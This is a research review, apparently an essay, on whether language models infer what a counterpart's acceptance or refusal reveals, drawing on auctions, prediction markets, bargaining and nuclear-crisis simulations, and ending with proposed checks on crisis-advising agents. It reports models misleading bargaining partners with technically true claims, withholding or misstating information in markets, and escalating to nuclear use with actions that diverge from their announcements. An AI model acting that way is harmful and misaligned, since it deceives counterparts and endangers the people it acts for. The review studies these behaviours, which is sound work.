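χ = (b − 2X) / (3 × (X + R/2 − b))

The numerator is the distance between her bid and the best bid, and the bracketed term in the denominator is the distance between her bid and the company's average value to its owner. In the first design, X is 1.50 and R is 4.50, so the best bid is 3.00 and the average value is 3.75. A bid of 3.45 gives 0.45 / (3 × 0.30) = 0.5. In the second design, a bid of 0.85 also gives 0.5.

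Bids give a less precise estimate of χ as χ rises. Increasing χ from 0 to 0.2 raises the bid from 3.00 to 3.28, but increasing it from 0.5 to 1 raises the bid only from 3.45 to 3.56. If a model's bids have a standard deviation of 0.30, the average of 30 bids has a standard error of about 0.055, half the difference between 3.45 and 3.56. With 400 bids, the standard error falls to 0.015. That many bids would not cost much, since Shah and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions in 2025 for under $400.

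In the first design, only bids from 3.00 to 3.56 correspond to a χ between 0 and 1, and the share of bids outside this range is worth reporting separately. If most of a model's bids are near 3.75, as people's were, cursedness is the wrong description of its mistake. The formula cannot be used in the third design, because neglect makes no difference there.

The model's estimate of the expected profit from a given bid is a more sensitive measure. For a bid of 3.00 in the first design, the right answer is 0.125. A fully cursed buyer would say 0.875, because she thinks the companies she gets, one in three, are worth 5.625 to her on average, when they are really worth 3.375. The two answers differ by a factor of seven, while the bids that a correct buyer and a cursed one would choose differ by less than a fifth. The experimenter should ask this question in a separate conversation, because it might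 prompt the model to consider the seller's decision and change its bid.

However, the estimate cannot replace the bid. In *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), three families of open models, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo, played small card games with part of the game hidden from each player. On average, their stated beliefs were further from the correct ones than those of a player who never updates, and only 15 of 159 comparisons went the other way. When the models' choices varied with the state of the game, Qwen's and Mistral's choices matched their stated beliefs more often than chance, but OLMo's did not. A model might therefore state the right profit and make the wrong bid, as many people did in Ali and colleagues' voting game.

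How the experimenter collects the answers can also distort the results. Khaleti and colleagues found that a tight limit on the length of a model's reasoning accounted for much of the apparent error. When they allowed five of the models up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments), those models closed at least 91% of the gap between their performance without reasoning and the calculator's. Asking for the answer before a model had formally ended its reasoning could also change the answer. Ending the reasoning first raised the weakest model's score in one market from 42% to 84%. A takeover test that cut the reasoning short could therefore find a high χ in a model that would have bid correctly if allowed to reason a little longer.

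## Do language models infer what others know from their trades and offers?

Language models can draw simple inferences from another trader's behaviour, but they usually fail when they have to work out what one trader concluded from watching another. The best evidence comes from a prediction market, where each model sees the others' trades before it responds. That should be easier than a takeover bid, where the buyer has to imagine the seller's answer in advance. Experiments in which models bargain with each other are less useful here, because the counterpart's agreement has no bearing on what the deal is worth.

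### Three traders and one price

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) had three language models trade shares that pay £1 if a company's profits pass a target and nothing otherwise. Whether profits pass the target depends on three facts, such as whether sales in a certain country exceed a million. Each fact is equally likely to be true or false, regardless of the others. Each model privately knows one or two of the facts, and together the models know all three. They trade in a fixed order, between one and three times each.

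Their counterpart is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell. It raises the price of the shares when traders buy and lowers it when they sell. A trader who wants to earn as much as possible in the current round should buy while the price is below the probability she gives to Yes, sell while it is above, and stop when the two are equal. The next trader can therefore infer her belief from the price and work backwards to what she knew.

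The four settings differ in who knows what and in what makes the shares pay. Each trader knows one fact in the first three settings and two in the Very Hard setting. The table compares the final price when everyone draws every correct inference with the final price when everyone uses only their own facts. The last column gives the probability of the correct answer implied by the median market's final price.

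| Setting | The shares pay if | The three facts | Price with correct inference | Price if traders use only their own facts | Median probability on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 1 | 0.75 | Almost 1 |
| Medium | All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, No | 0 | 0 | Almost 1 |
| Hard | All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 1 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Very Hard | Exactly two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

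These medians come from 1,772 markets that Galanis ran in January 2026. He formed twelve teams from eight models, ranging from the small open model gemma3:4b, the weakest, to Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest. In eight teams all three traders were the same model, and the other four teams were mixed. He also varied the number of rounds, the starting price, whether the models could post public comments, and whether their instructions told them to think about future rounds. In theory, the price should reach the truth in all four settings under all of these conditions.

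### How much inference the easier settings require

The Medium setting requires no inference about others, because the third trader always trades last and knows that one of the facts is No, so it knows the shares are worthless. Even so, 15.2% of the first-wave markets in this setting ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer. These mistakes come from misreading the rules or trading in the wrong direction, and some of the failures in the other settings must have the same cause.

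The Easy setting is better evidence of inference, because traders who ignored each other would leave the price at 0.75, whereas the median market got close to 1. The first trader knows that one fact is Yes and should raise the price to 0.75. The second trader knows that another fact is Yes. It should realise that the first would have lowered the price to 0.25 if its fact had been No, conclude that at least two facts are Yes, and raise the price to 1.

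A much cruder rule gives the same result in the Easy and Hard settings. A trader who buys whenever its own fact is Yes, without looking at the price, will push the price towards 1, which is correct in both. In the Very Hard setting the shares are worthless, so the same habit loses money. Galanis found that the weaker models took the price to about 0.75 in both the Hard and Very Hard settings, and he attributes their apparent success in the Hard setting to noisy trading. Each setting used a single fixed combination of facts, so we cannot tell from the prices alone how often the same habit helped in the Easy setting.

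The models also lost money by trading. A trader can always hold and earn nothing, and if everyone had made the right inferences, each would have gained £25 on average. Instead, they lost £46 on average. The first two traders lost money and the third made a little, as one might expect when the last trader can take advantage of the others' mistakes.

### Why the hardest setting needs more than two steps

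In the Very Hard setting, trader 1 knows facts B and C, trader 2 knows A and C, and trader 3 knows A and B. The shares pay if exactly two of the three facts are Yes. Each trader sees two Yeses, so the shares pay only if the fact that trader doesn't know is No. Each trader therefore starts with a probability of one half that the shares will pay.

1. Trader 1 sets the price at 0.5. If B and C had both been No, trader 1 would have known that the shares could not pay and would have set the price at 0. Everyone can now rule out that case.
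2. Trader 2 leaves the price at 0.5. If C had been No, trader 2 would have known that A was Yes and, from trader 1's price, that B was Yes too. That makes exactly two, so trader 2 would have raised the price to 1.
3. Trader 3 knows that A and B are Yes. Since trader 2 did not raise the price to 1, C must be Yes as well. All three facts are Yes, and trader 3 should lower the price to 0.

The price stays at 0.5 after trader 2's turn, and trader 3 has to learn from this. Trader 3 must imagine that C is No, work out what trader 2 would then have concluded from trader 1's trade, and infer from the unchanged price that trader 2 did not reach that conclusion. Trader 1's price gives the others no new information about the facts, because trader 2 can already see that C is Yes and trader 3 can already see that B is Yes. It matters only because trader 2 could have used it if C had been No.

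Suppose trader 3 does think about what trader 2 knows, but assumes that trader 2 looks only at its own facts. With A Yes and C No, trader 2 would then not know whether B was Yes, and would also set the price at 0.5. Trader 3 therefore learns nothing and leaves the price unchanged. Traders who ignore each other completely and traders who think only one step ahead would both produce a final price of 0.5. The five-clue bet that Milgrom and Stokey used has the same property.

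The median market also fell short in the Hard setting, where Trader 3 has to realise only that a trader who knew of a No would have set the price at 0. Neither of the others did, so all the facts are Yes. This takes one step of reasoning about each of two traders, so depth of reasoning alone can't explain why the median probability fell to 0.73. Keeping track of two people's information at once may be difficult in itself, as considering two firms' values was for the buyers in Martínez-Marquina and colleagues' experiment.

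A trader 3 who understood the whole argument might also have good reason to stay near 0.5. Let r be the chance that trader 2 would have made the inference in step 2 if C had been No, and suppose that trader 2 would otherwise have left the price at 0.5. If C is Yes, trader 2 leaves the price at 0.5 for certain. If C is No, it does so with probability 1 − r. Trader 3 should then set the price at

(1 − r) / (2 − r)

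which is 0 if trader 2 is sure to make the inference, 1/3 if the chance is one half, and above 0.4 if the chance is less than a third. Models that fail at this task most of the time may be right to expect little of each other. A price near 0.5 is thus consistent with neglect, with shallow reasoning and with justified doubt about the others.

### Newer models and the same ceiling

Galanis repeated the experiment in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 576 more markets. The next table shows how many markets ended within 0.1 of the truth for these models and for the four strongest teams of the first wave.

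| Setting | Four strongest teams, January 2026 | Frontier teams, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very Hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The newer models did better in the three easier settings but not in the hardest, where their markets ended near the wrong answer less often and near 0.5 more often. Across all the first-wave teams, 30.3% of Very Hard markets ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer, and 37.6% ended within 0.1 of 0.5. For the frontier teams, the figures were 10.4% and 66.0%. The strongest January teams already showed most of this change, with 9.0% of their markets ending near the wrong answer and 56.2% near 0.5.

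The frontier models clearly took some account of each other. If they had not, the price in the Hard setting would have stayed at 0.25, but about half of their markets there ended within 0.1 of 1. They could make the inference needed in the Hard setting, but not one that depended on another trader's inference.

Galanis likens this to the limit that experimenters find in people. He cites an estimate by Kneeland (2015) that 93% of people choose rationally, 44% can also reason to the third order, and 22% to the fourth. But his own experiment had no human traders, and the human estimates come from a different task. The Very Hard setting is a version of an old puzzle in which people can see the colour of everyone's hat but their own, and someone eventually works out her own colour because the others haven't worked out theirs. The models described the puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked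 them about it in a separate session, but judging by the reasons they gave for their trades, none of them recognised it in the market.

Several kinds of help, including public comments, made no detectable difference. In the hardest setting, trader 3 needed only an honest comment about fact C from either of the other traders. But the models tended to withhold information, and they withheld or misstated more of it in the harder settings. Galanis also gave the models summaries of the first wave in 1,728 further markets, but these did not improve prices either.

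These markets test a skill close to conditioning on acceptance. The market maker sells to anyone at its stated price, so a trader never has to work out what a deal is worth given that a better-informed party agrees to it. Traders instead learn from trades that have already happened, as second movers do in the compromise game. A model that fails at this would probably also fail at a harder version in which it had to imagine the trade first, but success in the Easy setting does not show that a model would pass even a simple version of that kind.

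### Could limits on computation cause trade by themselves?

Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, argue in theory that AI players could trade even when neither side has private information. By "trade" they mean, by analogy with the no-trade result, that the players fail to settle on strategies neither wants to change. No asset changes hands in their model, and players can't learn anything from each other's agreement, so the paper has no bearing on acceptance neglect. Each player commits to an endless sequence of moves that eventually repeats, and a more powerful player must use a longer repeating block. In matching pennies, one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If the players' blocks are the same length, each can choose a block that beats the other's move by move, so one of them always wants to change. If the blocks are 100 and 101 moves long, every move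 in one eventually meets every move in the other equally often. Only the overall share of heads then matters, and both players can settle close to half heads and half tails. Li and Deng prove that very powerful players of almost equal power can settle in every finite two-player game if their block lengths always differ, but may fail to in some games if the lengths are the same.

### What offers reveal in bargaining

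In experiments on bargaining between language models, the hidden information is usually the worst price the other side would accept, not what the item is worth. A buyer who would pay at most $2.60 for a kilo of rice gains 60 cents by buying it for $2.00, whether the seller would have taken $1.30 or $1.90. If he agrees at once, she may wish she had offered less, but the rice is still worth $2.60 to her. A buyer who inferred nothing from his agreement could pay more than she had to, but she could not suffer the winner's curse, because the item has no common value.

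*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studied bargaining of this kind with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Two copies of a model haggled over a grocery item for up to six rounds, making offers and sending messages at the same time. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so any price between them benefited both sides. In some negotiations, one side knew both limits and the other knew only the range its counterpart's limit fell in.

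A separate model, GPT-5.2, then read each conversation and rated how far the uninformed side trusted the informed side's claims, from 0 (very distrustful) to 4 (fully trusting). The average ratings were between 2.25 and 2.69, where 2 means weighing the claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them without pushing back. This trust was largely undeserved, since the informed side's average honesty was between 1.01 and 1.26 on a similar scale, where 1 means making claims that are misleading but technically true.

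Yet the trusting side got the better deals. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer took between 58% and 70% of the available gain, and when only the buyer knew them, the seller took between 62% and 68%. Bargaining theory predicts the opposite. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side opened with ambitious offers and the informed side moved towards them. The ratings describe how the messages read, and the offers may have followed a different logic, so the ratings are a poor guide to whether anyone lost money by being too trusting.

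Credulity is also a different mistake from acceptance neglect. A credulous buyer trusts the seller's claims too much, while a buyer who commits acceptance neglect infers too little from the seller's actions. A high score for one mistake is not evidence of the other, even though both involve failing to consider what the seller stands to gain. A buyer can also make a bad deal without making either mistake. When the researchers trained a smaller model to maximise its profit as a seller, one version sold at an average price above the untrained buyer's limit. That buyer knew its own limit and should have refused to pay more, whatever it believed about the seller.

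### Offers as signals of the buyer's type

Offers can reveal private information more reliably than messages, because a misleading offer may be expensive if the other side accepts it. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained over the quantity and total payment in a supply contract. The buyer knew whether demand would be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller knew only that the two were equally likely. Both knew that a unit cost $30 to make and would sell for $60. At these prices the best quantity is the average demand, so the right contract was for 80 units when demand was high and 40 when it was low.

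Buyers who made the first offer largely revealed whether their demand was high or low, asking for 77.8 units on average when it was high and 41.6 when it was low. A buyer with high demand can gain by acting as though demand were low, so that the seller asks for less. According to a classification of the models' reasoning, buyers with high demand tried this in 13.8% of their turns on average, compared with 1.3% for buyers with low demand. But buyers with high demand tried it least when they were impatient to close the deal, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

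Of these bargaining results, the sellers' opening offers bear most directly on whether models condition on acceptance. In theory, a seller who moves first should propose a contract that only a high-demand buyer would accept. If the buyer refuses, the seller learns that demand is low, and the two agree on a smaller contract in the next round. To design such an offer, the seller has to work out who would accept it. The models instead opened with 60.5 units on average, almost exactly midway between the right quantities for high and low demand. If demand is normally distributed with the standard deviation of 10 units given in the instructions, a contract for 60 units wastes about $366 with either type of buyer. That is 17% of what the two sides could share when demand is high and 38% when it is low.

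A seller who offers a contract suited to the average buyer seems to ignore what acceptance would reveal, much like a takeover buyer who bids based on the value of the average company. However, the average may just be a convenient opening offer, and most models corrected the quantity later, since they captured 95.4% of the possible gains before allowing for delay. Ignoring what acceptance reveals also has a different consequence here, because the seller's profit is the payment minus $30 a unit, regardless of demand. A seller who misjudges the buyer can ask for too little, but can't end up with a contract worth less than it appears.

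It is harder to tell whether sellers learned from the buyers' offers. When the buyer opened, the opening and final quantities had a correlation of 0.91. Sellers may have inferred the level of demand from the offer, but the correlation would be the same if they simply went along with whatever quantity the buyer proposed. The loss-making contracts do not settle the question either. Baseline models, the weakest of the three tiers, made agreements that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. In 79% of all loss-making cases, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn, although it knew the demand and the retail price. Liang and Xu trace these cases to miscalculated revenue.

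### From inference to action

A model that loses money to a better-informed counterpart may have failed to infer what the counterpart knows, or may have inferred it but not used it. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes *TERMS-Bench*, a test designed to distinguish these two failures. The tested model bargains over a price with a program that has a secret limit, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The wording of the program's messages reflects its stance in some versions but not in others.

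The experimenters run the same negotiation against a program under three conditions: the model draws its own conclusions about the program's secrets, receives the exact probabilities a perfect reasoner would have reached, or is told the secrets. They compare the results with those of the best possible strategy. Suppose a model earns 50 unaided, 60 with the correct probabilities and 65 with the secrets, while the best strategy earns 80. The model then loses 10 to poor inference, 5 to unavoidable uncertainty and 15 to failing to act well on full information.

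Zhang and colleagues tested 13 agents. The leading models reached nearly all the possible deals, but differed in how much they gained, how well they used the program's cues, and how accurate their beliefs about it were. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of good inference. As in the other bargaining studies, a model's earnings depend only on the price and its own limit, so the benchmark tests inference from a counterpart's behaviour, not conditioning on acceptance.

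Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked inside three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, for the source of their difficulty with strategic games. The models played a simple repeated game against an opponent with fixed habits, a version of poker, and a word game in which one player hides that he doesn't know the secret word. Just before a model chose its move, the researchers recorded its internal activity. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to predict the hidden facts of the game from that activity, and separately asked the model to estimate those facts.

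The probe was more accurate than the model's own statement in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method of reading the model's activity. Because a probe learns from the right answers, it might do some of the reasoning itself, so the researchers also trained an equally simple predictor on the raw information in the instructions. This predictor came close to the probe at estimating how often an opponent had chosen each move, but it was near chance on two other quantities that required more than counting, so the models had evidently done some of that reasoning. The models' internal estimates became less accurate when a problem took more steps, which fits the failure of stronger models in the hardest prediction market.

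The models also made poor use of their own estimates. According to Sobotka and colleagues, a player who acted optimally on the estimates the probe recovered would have earned more in about 95% of games. When the researchers altered a model's internal activity to represent a particular belief, its moves changed only slightly. Writing the belief into the instructions changed its moves more, but did not consistently raise its earnings.

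Of these games, poker is the most like a trade. A player who bets wins extra money only if someone matches the bet, and players tend to match when their cards are good. So the value of a bet, like that of an offer to buy a company, depends on who would accept it. Sobotka and colleagues measured what the models could infer about the opponents' cards from the bets so far, which again are actions already taken. They did not ask for the same estimate assuming that an opponent would match the next bet.

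People seem to struggle mostly at an earlier stage, since most voters in Esponda and Vespa's experiment chose correctly once they could see the other votes. Giving the open models the belief was not enough. The tasks differ, though, because a poker player who knows the odds still has to decide how much to bet and when to fold. A closer human parallel is the many participants in Ali and colleagues' game who knew what a vote would reveal and still voted wrongly.

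## What follows for escalation decisions made by AI agents?

An AI agent that advises or acts for one side in a crisis should lower its estimate of winning when the rival refuses to back down, and usually raise it when the rival offers to settle, because either response may rest on private information about the rival's strength. No published study appears to test whether language models make this inference in a crisis. Existing crisis simulations measure other things, and the evidence for expecting acceptance neglect in crises comes mainly from auctions, markets and card games.

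### How much a refusal should change the estimate

Suppose half of all rivals are strong and half are weak. The agent would win 20% of fights against strong rivals and 80% against weak ones, so its chance of winning is 50% before the rival acts. As in the earlier war example, the winner of a fight gets 0.9 and the loser gets nothing. A side that backs down keeps 0.35 and leaves 0.65 to the other.

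The agent makes a demand and the rival refuses. Strong rivals always refuse, and a quarter of weak ones refuse as a bluff. If half of 1,000 rivals are strong, 500 strong and 125 weak ones refuse. The agent would beat 100 of each, so its chance of winning is 200 in 625, or 32%. Fighting is therefore worth 0.29, and the agent should back down. An agent that ignores what the refusal implies about the rival's strength still puts its chance at 50%, values the fight at 0.45, and fights.

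If weak rivals bluff with probability b, the chance of winning after a refusal is (0.2 + 0.8b) / (1 + b).

| Weak rivals that bluff | Chance of winning after a refusal | Value of fighting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.18 | Back down |
| 25% | 32% | 0.29 | Back down |
| 50% | 40% | 0.36 | Fight |
| 75% | 46% | 0.41 | Fight |
| All | 50% | 0.45 | Fight |

The better choice changes when about 46% of weak rivals bluff. If they all bluff, a refusal reveals nothing and the original estimate of 50% is right.

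An offer to settle, by contrast, can be evidence that a rival is weak. Suppose strong rivals offer an even split a quarter of the time and weak ones offer it three-quarters of the time. The agent would beat 65% of the rivals who make the offer, so fighting them is worth 0.585, more than the 0.5 it would get by accepting. An agent that takes into account what the offer implies about the rival's strength rejects it and fights, while one that doesn't values a fight at 0.45 and accepts.

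The outcome that needs both sides' consent can change within a single crisis. After a demand, war happens only if both sides stand firm, so an agent that fails to condition on the other side's willingness tends to fight too much. After an offer, peace happens only if both sides agree, and the same mistake leads to too little fighting. Training an agent out of this mistake should make it more cautious about refusing demands and more aggressive towards rivals who want to settle.

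Neglect also matters only when a fight looks attractive on average. If war were so destructive that the winner kept less than 0.7, an agent that ignored the refusal would value fighting at less than 0.35 and back down anyway. Many nuclear crises presumably involve that much destruction.

In a crisis, a side may have private information about its resolve, meaning how much it is willing to suffer. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) treats uncertainty about resolve as central to deterrence. If a rival refuses because it cares more about the territory, rather than because it has a better army, the refusal should change the agent's forecast of what the rival will do next but not its estimate of who would win.

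### What models forecast in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) recorded what models expected of a rival before choosing their own actions. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores. Before choosing, each model assessed the rival's credibility, forecast its next action, and announced an intention that it was free to ignore.

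| Model | Average error of forecasts (points) | Average bias (positive if the rival escalated more than forecast) | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

Most forecasts were fairly close in points, but very different actions can have similar scores at the low end of the scale. Large military exercises score 40 and strikes deep in the rival's territory score 90, so a model that expected exercises and faced deep strikes was off by only 50 points. The serious errors were at the nuclear end. When a model underestimated its rival, the average error was 135 to 179 points, depending on the model.

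The models did revise their views of each other. Each saw its rival's announcements and actions over the last five turns, along with a fading record of the rival's worst betrayals. Claude concluded that GPT-5.2 habitually bluffed, threatening more than it carried out. This was a fair description of games without a deadline, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of those against the other models. In games with a deadline, its median peak escalation was 900, up from 175 without one, and it won six of eight.

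GPT-5.2's opponents still expected its earlier behaviour. In one deadline game, Claude was close to outright victory on the second-last turn and took an earlier unfulfilled threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings just before losing to a nuclear attack. In one of these games, it noted that repeated false alarms might hide a real strike but still forecast a lesser action.

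Claude and Gemini estimated how often GPT-5.2 bluffed when there was always another turn, then applied that rate when GPT-5.2 was about to lose everything. These were bad inferences, but they weren't acceptance neglect. An agent that neglects what a refusal reveals doesn't update its estimate, whereas Claude and Gemini had formed a definite view of how often GPT-5.2 bluffed.

GPT-5.2's own forecasts look more like the cautious updating that Tingley and Wang found in people, since it kept predicting restraint as contrary evidence accumulated. Once Claude's games reached the nuclear threshold, Claude usually escalated further than it had announced. Its opponents could see this in the record but did not adapt. GPT-5.2 attributed the gap between Claude's announcements and its actions to poor self-control. But Payne does not compute what a perfect reasoner would have forecast from the same record,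 so we don't know how far the forecasts fell short.

The simulation couldn't have tested whether models overlook what a refusal reveals about a rival's hidden strength, because no strength was hidden. Both sides saw the military balance every turn, and territory moved towards whichever side chose the more escalatory action. The main fact the rules hid was whether an escalation was accidental. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of going further than the model intended, and only the side responsible knew when this happened. Otherwise, a model had to guess only what its rival was willing to do.

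### Why no model conceded

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 45 choices, or 6.9%. When models de-escalated, they used less force without giving anything up.

An agent that ignored what refusals reveal would rarely concede, but under these rules most other agents would rarely concede either. The less escalatory side loses territory, and the scenario texts warn players that they will lose their allies, their standing or their government if they back down. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. His design cannot distinguish these explanations from the effect of the game's incentives.

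The pattern also appears outside his game. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier simulation of eight nations run by language models, in which no model de-escalated over the course of play.

Finding the rival credible did not determine how far the models escalated either. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, and they reached nuclear use on turn 4 and a knockout on turn 7. When GPT-5.2 played itself, credibility was also high, but neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

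### Conflict where nobody has a secret

Models also fight when neither side has private information to neglect. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini play 320 games in which each agent repeatedly chose to attack or do nothing. Any attack ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent were attacking a peaceful rival, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. War broke out in 65% of the two-player games in which agents did not know how long play would last. The share fell to 42.5% when they could send public messages, and rose to 100% when they knew there would be exactly ten periods.

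The agents all knew the payoffs and had no private information about strength, so these games can't show acceptance neglect. The agents also had little behaviour to learn from, since 51 of the 52 wars in the basic version began in the first period, before either agent had seen the other act.

There were fewer wars when agents could send messages, but this isn't evidence that they infer anything from what a rival says. By Chupilkin's description, agents could read each other's messages only in later periods. Yet 33 of the 34 wars in the version with messages began in the first period, compared with 51 first-period wars in the version without them, so nearly the whole drop happened before any agent could have read a message. The prospect of exchanging messages, or the mention of it in the instructions, seems to have made agents more willing to wait.

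In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested models without a rival who could respond to their choices. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about escalation, and asked for a recommendation from a fixed list. In the escalation scenarios, the options ranged from no escalation to the use of nuclear force. Each question stands alone and no answer counts as correct, so the benchmark measures how often a model recommends a nuclear threat or strike, and how much this varies.

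The share of responses that favoured a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Averaged across models, it was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

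Wording can affect a model's choices as much as the facts of the case. In a dispute over Greenland simulated in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), the share of escalatory choices rose from 10.7% to 28.6% when the instructions primed the models for coercion. Framing, payoffs and a model's general tendencies can all produce a high rate of escalation in a simulation, so a high rate is poor evidence of neglect.

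### Games in which strength is hidden

The closest substitutes for a crisis in which each side's strength is hidden from the other are card and board games. In the poker games that Sobotka and colleagues studied, models estimated their opponents' hidden cards but used the estimates badly. *Readable Minds* (2026), another study of poker, suggests a different failure. Its agents kept notes on how their opponents played. Of 56 descriptions, 55.4% pointed in the right direction, which is not reliably better than chance. But agents with a memory changed their play about twice as much after first describing an opponent as agents without a memory did at an arbitrary point. The agents with a memory seem to have acted on weak evidence as though it were good.

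*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) uses a chess variant in which players can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another, and win by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On each turn, the model chose a move and separately gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had rated at least 50% likely to be royal, but only one was.

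This may be the closest thing to acceptance neglect in any of these games. Joshi points out that a piece open to capture is less likely to be the royal one. Being able to take it is therefore evidence that it is worth less, as a seller's agreement is in the takeover problem, and the model doesn't appear to have allowed for that. But the opponent was a simple program, and the four other configurations Joshi tested made only 8 to 24 such captures each. This model had already come last for calibration on another benchmark, so plain overconfidence might explain most of the result.

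An agent can also choose well without correctly inferring what kind of counterpart it faces. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model playing against an opponent that moved at random identified the opponent correctly only 26% of the time. It still chose the best action 87% of the time, because the same action was safe against almost any opponent. An agent that backs down in a crisis might be right to do so without having learned anything from its counterpart's refusal.

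### Do the trading errors carry over?

The argument for applying these findings to escalation decisions is that trading and escalation require the same inference. An agent in a crisis has to ask how likely it is to win if the rival stands firm, just as a takeover buyer has to ask what a company is worth if its owner agrees to sell. GPT-4o failed to make the equivalent inference in auctions.

People make this mistake in the compromise game as well as in takeover bids. If the cause is difficulty in reasoning through cases, the mistake should persist in conflicts.

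That is an argument by analogy, though, and nobody has tested it directly. GPT-4o, the model that overpaid in auctions, is also old. GPT-5-mini came closer to the theoretical profits in the auctions, and the frontier models in Galanis's prediction markets could often make single-step inferences. Learning from a refusal that has already happened also takes a single step, so a current model may well manage it. It might still fail when it has to plan for a refusal that hasn't happened yet.

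Crises also unfold over many moves, which gives an agent time to learn. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) reports evidence suggesting that models can learn in a roughly Bayesian way when they play repeatedly in a stationary environment, meaning one whose workings do not change. GPT-5.2's opponents show how this learning can fail when the environment does change. Sobotka and colleagues also found that models gave too much weight to the first and most recent things they saw, and that their beliefs drifted further from correct updating as play went on. Repeated play may therefore help an agent facing a rival who behaves consistently, but hurt it if the rival is waiting for a deadline.

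Rivals who talk can reveal more than those who only act, and repeated play makes lying less worthwhile. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes agents built for a competition in bargaining and persuasion. When one of these agents was the seller and the buyer caught it bluffing, the buyer bought less for the rest of the game, and the seller lost more than it had gained from the bluff. But rivals can also use talk to mislead. Payne's models did roughly what they had announced in only 50% to 75% of turns.

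Finally, even a proven case of neglect wouldn't show that AI agents start too many wars, because whether neglect makes war more or less likely depends on who has to consent. Neglect seems to be a plausible weakness, worth testing for in any system that advises on a crisis. But it is not yet a reason to predict escalation, and the simulations already contain more obvious causes of it.

### Safeguards that the human evidence suggests

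People do better when they see the possible cases laid out, and operators can require an agent to lay them out too. They should ask the agent how often a strong rival would refuse, how often a weak one would, and the chance of beating each. A short program can then calculate the chance of winning given a refusal, as in the table above. If the agent estimates that strong rivals always refuse and that a quarter of weak ones do, the program returns 32%, even if the agent would have given a different number when asked directly. The program should also repeat the calculation for several bluff rates (the share of weak rivals that refuse), because the agent is least likely to know that figure.

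A second check needs no information about the real rival. As *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) explains, a player's beliefs after each possible signal, weighted by how likely each signal is, must average to its earlier belief. In the example, the rival refuses 62.5% of the time, which leaves the agent with a 32% chance of winning, and backs down 37.5% of the time, which would have meant an 80% chance. These average to 50%. An agent that says 50% before the demand, 50% after a refusal and 80% after a retreat has made a mistake, because its answers after the demand average to 61%. The check does not catch an agent that answers 50% every time, even though that agent has learned nothing from the rival's behaviour.

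The agent should wait for the rival's answer before committing to a response, if it can. Seeing the other side's choice helped people a great deal in the voting task but only a little in the compromise game, so the gain may be small. Delay has other benefits too. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* lists slowing a problem down and taking the opponent's point of view among the things crisis bargaining often demands of leaders.

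Asking an agent for an estimate is not enough. Payne's models had to forecast the rival's move and explain how their own action fitted the forecast, and they still misjudged the most dangerous turns. However, nobody asked them what a refusal by the rival would imply. Since models often fail to act on their own estimates, a person or a simple rule should compare the value of fighting with the value of backing down, and the agent should have to justify any choice that goes against the result.

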